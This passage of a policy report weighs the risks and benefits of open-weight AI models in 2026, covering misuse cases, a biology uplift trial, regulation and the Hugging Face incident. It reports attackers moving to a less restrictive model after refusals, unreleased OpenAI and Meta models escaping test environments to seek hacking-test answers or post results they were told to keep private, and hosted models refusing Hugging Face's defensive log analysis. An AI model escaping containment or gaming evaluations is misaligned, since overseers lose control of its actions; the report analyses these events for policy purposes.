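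A smaller case better supports the argument against open weights. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a Chinese-speaking attacker who had DeepSeek's model look for vulnerable systems and start attacks without human intervention. He probably worked alone and had 460 targets, mostly in China and neighbouring countries. He chose DeepSeek after trying Claude and other models, according to IANS Research's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026). *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, adds that Western services had refused the offensive tasks.

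If that is right, the closed models' safeguards worked, and the attacker moved to a model that would help. An open release can add risk in this way even when better closed models exist. But Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to attacks he carried out by hand, so DeepSeek's model may have added little harm. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, which an attacker could have used without the weights.

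State-linked groups seem to make a similar choice. Taiwanese researchers found them mostly using DeepSeek, which is less capable than other models but cheap and less likely to refuse, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks*. Some groups had also succeeded with Claude Code and ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that these groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI. The increase may have other causes, such as political tension, and groups that can use several models would probably not stop if one disappeared.

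### Misuse of closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that people can also do a great deal of harm with a closed model. It covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In one intrusion, it stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

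Suspected members of the criminal collective ShinyHunters also used Claude. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks.

In the worked example, a closed model either blocks an attacker or does not. In these cases, Anthropic stopped the attackers, but only after they had stolen a lot of data. A comparison of open and closed models should therefore count the harm done with the closed model before the company notices. Still, Anthropic could not have stopped the attackers if they had been using a downloaded model.

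The misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or the Mythos models, which are its strongest and have stricter safeguards. The safeguards may have prevented misuse, but fewer people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

Counts of documented cases probably understate misuse of open models relative to closed ones, though nobody knows by how much. Anthropic can search requests to its own service for misuse. Researchers learned about the Taiwan attack from an online archive of the hackers' files, and Unit 42 found its attacker because he had accidentally exposed his workspace. A more careful attacker with a downloaded model might leave no evidence of which model he used.

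### Biology

The danger in biology is that a model could help someone without training make a pathogen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help by giving 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory to carry out five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory methods.

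Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. AI seemed to help more with growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

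The result is reassuring, but not strong evidence that AI does not help. The researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Fewer did, so the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, so a real attacker would face difficulties that they did not. On the other hand, a trained biologist might get more from a model than a novice who cannot tell when its advice is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case.

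All the models in the trial were closed, but they ran without classifiers, as downloaded models can. Open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, so the trial gives a rough idea of how much help people could get from an open model by 2026. The strongest open models today may help more. But the comparison was with the internet alone, so the trial cannot show how much another open model adds for someone who has already downloaded an older one.

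Newer tests of open-weight models have had mixed results. The developers of Inkling and Hy4 found little added danger, while outside testers reported high scores on some biology benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and weaker refusals in GLM-5.2 than in American models. High benchmark scores don't necessarily mean that a model would be much help in practice, because leading closed models were already beating experts on such tests when they gave novices only modest help in the laboratory.

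A gap of a few months between closed and open models would also help defenders less in biology than in hacking. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine usually takes much longer to develop, produce and distribute.

### Small steps and a rising total

The marginal-risk framework has a serious weakness when developers keep releasing models. If each developer compares its model with the last one released, each release can seem to add little risk while the total risk grows.

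Suppose, again with invented numbers, that open models cause $20 million of expected harm a year, and that developers consider a release acceptable if it raises the current level of harm by less than 10 percent. Each new model raises it by 9 percent, so every release passes. After 12 releases the expected harm is $56 million a year, almost three times the starting level. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little, but none had to consider whether a total of $56 million was acceptable.

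Hacking scores rose in a similar way in the summer of 2026. The best open-weight model's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in about two months, ending with the release of GLM-5.3 in August. Moonshot could still fairly have called its release of Kimi K3 during that period a small step, because the model beat GLM-5.2 by only 8 points.

Kapoor and colleagues do not require analysts to use the latest model as the baseline, so a developer following their framework can report both how much its model adds to the best one already available and how much it adds to what people could do on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. The first comparison helps the developer decide whether holding back the release would prevent any harm. The second helps governments and defenders see how much the danger has grown in total. A developer should not take the blame for the whole increase, since other companies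 caused most of it, but someone needs to measure it. DeepSeek's promise to record both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each harm is a start, if the company publishes the results.

### Whether withholding one model helps

People who defend open release often reply that keeping one model private changes little when attackers can download an equal one. For many targets, even an old model may be enough. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could break into most networks if someone built good hacking software around it. The attack on Taiwan, which involved weak passwords, makes this plausible. The claim that an old model is enough is less convincing for well-protected software such as web browsers, because in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 succeeded at some difficult exploits on which the earlier open models had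 all failed. A new model can therefore add a lot of risk for a browser with millions of users while adding almost none for a small company with poor security.

The reply works best for a company whose model only matches what is already available. A company whose model is clearly ahead can only argue that a rival is likely to publish an equal one soon. The benefit of withholding the model then depends on how long that takes. If the model in the worked example adds $40 million of harm a year, holding it back prevents about $4.6 million of harm if a rival publishes an equal one six weeks later, and the full $40 million if none appears for a year.

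With leads as short as they were in the summer of 2026, one developer withholding its weights would usually delay misuse by only a few weeks. But if the three or four companies that could publish such a model all waited a year, they would prevent nearly all of that year's extra harm, even though each could correctly argue that its own decision made little difference. The argument about equal models is therefore a good reason to expect little from a single cautious company, but not for all of them to publish.

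Keeping a model closed does not guarantee the delay, either. The programmer antirez, who considers open weights the mildest of the risks from AI, points out that a closed model is only a few terabytes and that one person with access could leak it. A stolen model would give attackers most of what a public release would, and defenders might not know that the attackers had it.

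## What open weights contribute to safety and competition

Supporters of open release argue that it has benefits as well as a low marginal risk. They say published weights make AI safer, because outsiders can study the models and use them to defend themselves, and prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and its price. Some of these benefits would remain even with a few extra weeks of testing before each release, but others might not.

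### What researchers can do with the weights

Researchers with a model's weights can record the numbers inside it while it works, change some of them and see how the answer changes, while hosted access lets them send questions and read answers. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), some research on interpretability (how a model arrives at its answers) and alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) needs access to the weights. Testers with the weights can also attack the model with the same public tools a criminal would use.

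Concordia AI and Fangcun AI ran the shutdown tests of DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's programming interface, so when the models seemed to recognise a test, neither group could examine their internals to see how this affected the results. Someone with the weights could look for the internal signal that accompanies this recognition, try to suppress it, and run the test again.

Several studies described earlier required access to model weights, including Anthropic's tests of an altered GLM-5.3, O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on models trained without toxic text, and the backdoor experiment by Pillar Security and Fujitsu. Outsiders could not have run these experiments on a closed model through an ordinary chat service. Anthropic, the best-known critic of the July letter, could examine GLM-5.3, a rival's model, in a way that its developer, Z.ai, cannot examine Claude.

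Downloaded weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a hosted model may be changed or retired by its developer. But the weights alone don't let anyone repeat the training.

Researchers increasingly use open weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers that use language models. Of the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT models were still the most common choice. Most of these papers are applied, so the figure does not show how much safety research depends on open weights.

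Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The study suggests the loss would affect some researchers more than others. By its adjusted figures, 37.1 percent of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2 percent of papers without a visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5 percent of papers used other open-weight models, so those researchers would have alternatives, though perhaps weaker ones.

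### Whether inspection leads to repairs

*Media Monitor* reports that some experts compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system whose flaws a large community finds and patches. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, similarly argues that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, but that this also allows people to fix them (Cybernews, *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*).

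The comparison with Linux is limited because models are harder to repair. A programmer who finds a mistake in Linux can often point to the faulty line and rewrite it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a repair usually means adding a filter outside the model or training it further, which may weaken something else. A person who wants a model's harmful abilities also has no reason to install the repair (see the first section). The signatories of Microsoft's letter give no example of a released model that outsiders made safe.

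Inspecting open weights does help with later models, including closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies with closed models frequently adopt risk-reduction techniques that others developed on open weights. If a university team finds a better way to detect jailbreaks by studying an old open model, OpenAI and Anthropic can use it too. The same report described the techniques for protecting open-weight models as immature, and companies have little incentive to improve them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

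*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, also defends openness. It argues that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model, so open research should produce filters and other tools that anyone can put around a model. These tools would help a hospital or bank that wants to run a model safely, but an attacker would leave them out.

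Developers could provide much of the research benefit by giving selected researchers access to a closed model's weights. But a company is unlikely to select its harshest critics, whereas open release lets anyone study the model. Most of the research doesn't need a new model on launch day, so delaying release by a few weeks for testing would do researchers little harm.

### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

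The best example of open weights helping a defender comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an AI agent system broke in over a weekend through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The system then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was already using a language model to sort its security alerts.

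The company then had to work out what the agents had done, from a log of more than 17,000 events:

1. It first sent the material to leading models through commercial programming interfaces. The log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker.
2. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers.
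3. Agents using GLM-5.2 reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours, where Hugging Face would normally have expected days.

Running the model locally also meant that the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in after it had come to light, because the frontier models it had access to refused the work. Philip Rathle of the software company Neo4j described this inaccurately to Cybernews, saying that Hugging Face was defending itself with open models because it could not access capable enough frontier ones. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* names Claude Fable 5 as the likely model that refused, but this is a guess because Hugging Face did not identify the providers. The newspaper also mentions wider complaints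 from security researchers that Anthropic's guardrails obstruct defensive work.

Hugging Face distributes open models and was one of the first 25 signatories of the July letter, so it had an interest in telling this story. But it wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack.

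A closed-model company could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance and relaxing its filters for them. That would have been enough for the log analysis at Hugging Face if Hugging Face had already been approved. It would be less help to an organisation that nobody had thought to approve, or to one that cannot send stolen passwords to another company during an incident.

The case also gives a rough idea of how a delayed release can affect defenders. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about four weeks before the investigation. If Z.ai had spent another month testing it, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, which might have done the job more slowly or less well. But GLM-5.2 was good enough even though it was months behind the best closed models. Defenders in this position need a capable open model that will answer them, but they don't need immediate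 access to the strongest model.

### Power and local control

According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. If only three or four companies have capable AI, they decide who may use it, for what and at what price. A government with authority over those companies can also make those decisions for their customers abroad. Once the weights are public, neither the companies nor the government can take the model away.

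In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic's closed models Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks, after the White House raised a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Organisations that relied on the models had to stop, reports Digitalic's *Revolut molla Claude per un'AI cinese installata in casa*. When a company runs a model on its own servers, nobody else can switch it off. This protects users from arbitrary government decisions, but it also means that a government can't switch off downloaded copies of a model it discovers to be dangerous.

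Open weights also spread the use of powerful AI much more than the ability to build it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the public depends on a few companies continuing to publish their weights. Alibaba has already withheld the full version of its newest flagship model. People can keep the weights already released, but these become less useful as other models improve. The report still describes open weights as critical for poorer regions, which could otherwise be excluded from developing AI, because people there can adapt an existing model without paying to train one.

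Amodei worries most about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the most powerful models and uses them for war or repression. He points out in his post for Anthropic that whether such models are open hardly matters, since the most dangerous one might be given only to an army. That seems right. Weaker open models might help a country avoid depending on foreign companies, but they would not put it on equal terms with a government that kept a much stronger model to itself.

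Seger doesn't apply her argument to every model. She led an earlier paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which concluded that the risks of some highly capable models could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits of open release. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly states that some models might enable serious misuse if their weights were open, while others might concentrate a lot of power if they were closed. It is hard to tell which kind a model is without testing it, so the concentration argument is a reason not to ban open models, but gives little reason to test them less.

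Local control also protects privacy. An organisation that runs the model on its own computers does not have to send patient records or source code to anyone. The digital bank Revolut runs a model from the Chinese company Z.ai on machines outside China instead of using Z.ai's online service, so its engineers' requests do not reach Z.ai. The bank still cannot check how Z.ai trained the model.

### How much money companies save

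Revolut has given the most detailed figures on cost. It had used Anthropic's Claude Code under strict budgets, because some engineers were spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month with little visible return. In April 2026 it began running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 itself, and later moved to GLM-5.3. The system runs on 56 Nvidia B200 chips and serves about 2,000 engineers. David Abitbol, who runs Revolut's AI infrastructure, put the cost at about $0.30 per million tokens, roughly a tenth of what the bank had paid Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Key4biz's *Revolut molla Claude e preferisce modello open weight cinese*.

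The true saving is probably smaller than 90 percent, because that figure may leave out cloud services, specialist staff and monitoring. Digitalic adds that Abitbol did not make clear whether Revolut owns or rents the chips. Accounts of his figures also sometimes describe the 90 percent as a fall in the price of each token and sometimes as a fall in total spending. These are different once the limits on use disappear. If engineers used three times as many tokens at a tenth of the price, the bill would fall by 70 percent.

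Revolut also reported that engineers wrote code in 60 percent less time and finished tasks in 70 percent less. It changed the model and removed the limits at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. A smaller company might not get the same results, because Revolut's engineers had to do a lot of work to cut the time the model took to begin an answer from about 14 seconds to 1.7. The bank still sends some requests, such as those involving images, to closed models.

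Other companies report more modest savings or give no figures. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, AT&T cut the cost of some advanced tasks by as much as 56 percent, with a 2 percent drop in quality, after it began using software that routes each task to a suitable model. The software chooses among models that include cheap open ones, so open weights account for only part of that saving. SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. In a Capgemini survey cited by Cybernews, nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies planned to use more open-weight AI over the next year.

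Even after the corrections, the savings are probably large for companies that use a lot of AI. They also don't depend on releasing models quickly. Revolut was already running GLM-5.1 while Z.ai tested GLM-5.3, so a longer test would have delayed an upgrade without ending the savings.

### The July letter and the people who signed it

Twenty-five companies and organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter in his first post on X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. By 2 August, Willison had counted 235 signatories.

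Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a small business or university use advanced AI without training its own, create competition among chip makers, cloud services and model developers, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also defend distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique, and want narrow rules against unlawful copying. A broad rule against distillation could block open models whose developers copied nothing.

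On safety, proponents of open weights argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

Nearly every kind of signatory has something to gain:

| Signatories | Examples | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Anyone who runs a model needs chips |
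| Hosting companies | Together AI, Fireworks AI, CoreWeave | They can rent out models they did not pay to train |
| Developers of open models | Mistral, Arcee AI, OpenAI | Restrictions could block their releases |
| Business users | Uber, DoorDash, Siemens | Cheaper AI and more suppliers |
| Security companies | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | Models for defensive work, and customers who need protection |
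| Non-profits | Mozilla, EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | Openness is part of their mission |

None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the three best-known companies missing. OpenAI and Google signed within days. Their signatures count for a little more than the others because both earn money from closed models, although OpenAI also has open-weight models to protect.

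The appeal to American leadership is awkward because the strongest open models are Chinese. Fortune (2026) pointed out that China's president, Xi Jinping, was making much the same case for openness at the time, and that Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent". American companies save money with these models whichever country leads, so this objection weakens the economic argument less than the patriotic one.

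The letter is weakest on testing. Its signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for a product a company can recall. With open weights, everyone who wants the dangerous version may already have it by the time anyone demonstrates the harm. The signatories praise the testing outsiders can do after release but don't mention what a developer should do before it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends a similar default more carefully, arguing that powerful open models should be legal unless the risk is unacceptable and there is no less burdensome way to reduce it. Applying that standard still requires someone to measure the risk before release.

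### Why Anthropic did not sign

Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This argument is fairly credible because he is opposing a ban that would probably help Anthropic's sales.

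He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejected their claims that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The evidence so far supports his caution. Hugging Face's investigation shows that an open model can help a defender, but the attacker who chose DeepSeek after other services refused him also benefited from one.

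Amodei would use tests to decide whether open models are more dangerous, but Cybernews quotes his colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". According to Axios, critics such as David Sacks suspect that the companies calling for scrutiny want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. That objection would be weaker against a test requirement that covered both open and closed models, though large companies could still afford the tests more easily.

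### Incidents with models that nobody could download

Supporters of open weights can also point out that some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 involved models that were unavailable to the public. OpenAI disclosed two of them within a week in July, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In the attack on Hugging Face, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment to look for the answers to a hacking test. In the other, an unreleased model that had been instructed to keep its benchmark results private hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

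These cases support the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe. They also support the complaint about secrecy, because Hugging Face published its account of the attack before OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, and OpenAI apparently waited at least ten weeks to disclose the GitHub incident.

The two incidents are poor evidence that open models are safer, though. Closed-model companies have the most capable models, so we would expect the most capable AI agents to escape from their laboratories first, whether or not open models are safer. Both incidents happened during internal testing or use. A developer that plans to publish its weights has to run much the same tests on its own machines before release, and its agents could escape in the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the attack to a new aeroplane falling on bystanders during a test flight.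 The bystanders would be harmed regardless of what the manufacturer planned to do with the plane.

OpenAI's response to the GitHub incident illustrates an advantage of keeping control of the weights. The company took the model out of use, strengthened the safeguards and then returned it to internal use. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have done this only with its own copy.

A fair comparison would count the harm from open and closed models of similar ability, with similar numbers of users and an equal chance of detecting misuse. Nobody has these figures, and equal detection may be impossible because misuse of downloaded models is so hard to detect.

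Open release also would not have let outsiders examine the two OpenAI models in time, because developers publish weights when they consider a model finished, and these models caused trouble before that. To catch such problems, outsiders would need access while the developer is still testing, whether or not it later publishes the weights.

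## Who can require testing before weights are published

Of the European Union, the United States and China, only the EU has a law that requires developers to test their most powerful models for severe risks, whether or not they publish the weights. American federal testing is voluntary and, according to press reports, leaves out open-weight models. China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public.

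| | Who must comply | What they must test | When | Who checks | Developers who publish from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Severe risks, with adversarial testing | No date in the law; a voluntary code expects a report before release | The European Commission's AI Office | Must comply if the model is available in the EU |
| US federal government | Nobody; developers of closed models may volunteer | Hacking skill, on a classified benchmark | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | The National Security Agency, with other agencies | Outside the scheme |
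| California | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Nothing specific; large developers publish their own risk assessments | By release | The state's attorney general | No exemption, but enforcement is hard |
| China | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Mainly content and the security of the service | Before the service opens | The Cyberspace Administration | The authorities can block the service |

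### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation it otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic technical information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data.

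This relief ends when a model has what the Act calls systemic risk, roughly meaning that it is capable enough to cause large-scale harm. One reason for caution about open release, given in the Act's preamble, is that a model may be harder to bring into compliance once its weights are out.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of training tokens. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total. The figures for GLM-5.3 below assume that it uses a tenth of its 320 billion parameters for each token and that it trained on 30 trillion tokens.

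| Model | Parameters at work per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5.3 (assumed figures) | 32 billion | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek V3, the base model for R1, used about a third of the threshold amount of training compute. GLM-5.3 might also fall below the threshold, although it is far better at hacking than Llama 3.1. The estimate for GLM-5.3 leaves out reinforcement learning, which counts towards the total and which Z.ai used heavily, so the true figure could be above the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. For open weights, this power may matter more than the threshold, but the Commission would have to use it before the developer publishes them.

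Article 55 gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

Article 55 does not require a developer to wait for official approval. A July 2025 code of practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a safety report, normally before release, and in many cases to bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55.

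These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Z.ai, whose revenue is still small, the maximum fine would be €15 million. A withdrawal order could remove a model from European hosts and download sites, but not from the machines of people who already have it.

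The Act covers foreign developers that make a model available in the EU, including as a free download. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source. A company with European customers has good reason to comply, but one that only posts files online and has no European business could probably ignore a fine, at least for a while.

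### Federal testing in the United States

CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission once the weights are public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but before then it needs the developer's cooperation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI already had them. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a different role from that of an independent regulator. Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

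On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing framework. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out these steps:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for advanced hacking skill.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
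3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so it could miss a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The order also prohibits using this part of it to require a licence or approval for publishing a model.

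The order does not mention open weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that they fall outside federal testing, citing people briefed at the White House on 4 August. Those people described a framework that defines a covered model as closed-source and rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported that the framework exempted open-weight models, but added that officials had told companies they might extend it to cover such models. A week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) said such an extension was reportedly being prepared. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The exclusion is well reported, but no official text confirms it, and it may have changed since August.

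Chinese models would probably stay outside the framework even if officials stopped excluding them. It relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The exclusion also produces odd results for American companies. In August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, had got onto the internet during a cyber test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that it makes no sense to test 1.2 less than 1.1 just because Meta chose to release it openly. If anything, 1.2 needs more testing, since Meta cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

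In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a one-page accord with the White House. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check how Meta or Nvidia tests an open model before release, but the accord is voluntary and no Chinese company signed it.

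### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

The most ambitious federal proposal began as a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. It would apply to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these companies would have to disclose their risk assessments before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give CAISI a legal basis and $100 million a year for three years.

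The revenue limit would exempt small start-ups from expensive audits, but it works poorly for open-weight models. Z.ai, which developed the best open-weight hacking model, earned about a fifth of the limit in 2025, so it could be exempt even if American law applied to it. Alibaba and Tencent would be over the limit.

The draft's authors split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which would require developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Democrats won both houses of Congress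 in November, which should help her, but any bill that has not passed by early January has to start again in the new Congress.

A second bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, would promote American open models. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to remove obstacles to their use and to assess models from "foreign adversaries" for risks such as weak safeguards and help with biological weapons. It passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, five days after its introduction. Public assessments of Chinese models would be useful, but the bill would not require anyone to test a model before release. American models would qualify for promotion based on who made them, with no safety condition.

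California's SB 53 has required some disclosure since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe outside evaluators' role. The law does not prescribe any particular test. Its definition of deployment includes letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights counts. But few open-weight models are likely to have crossed the threshold. Even if all 320 billion of GLM-5.3's parameters were used on each token, training on 30 trillion tokens would take 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over half the threshold.

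New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has its own frontier safety law. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bring all three under federal law. The three states can do little about a Beijing laboratory with no American business except act against companies that offer its models within their borders.

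### China's rules on services

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Development work that does not reach the Chinese public is exempt, so posting weights for download does not by itself trigger these duties. Most of the large developers also run chatbots in China, so they go through an assessment anyway, but it mainly covers what the chatbot tells users.

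A separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers frontier risks. Its third version came out in September 2026. It lists dangers such as models that deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or give themselves permissions they should not have. Fangcun AI and Concordia AI tested for these problems. But The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found the framework imposes no mandatory duties tied to a model's capability. DeepSeek's risk policy is also voluntary.

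The commerce ministry's October proposal to ban exports of offensive cyber technology could matter more than the framework. Officials could treat publishing a model's weights as an export, which would require a developer to know how well its model can hack before releasing it. Such a rule would not cover biological risks or loss of control, and the government might enforce it more to keep valuable technology in the country than to protect people abroad.

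### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026, an export-control order took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2. The timing became an argument against restricting any single model, since anyone who lost access to Anthropic's models could download a Chinese one for free.

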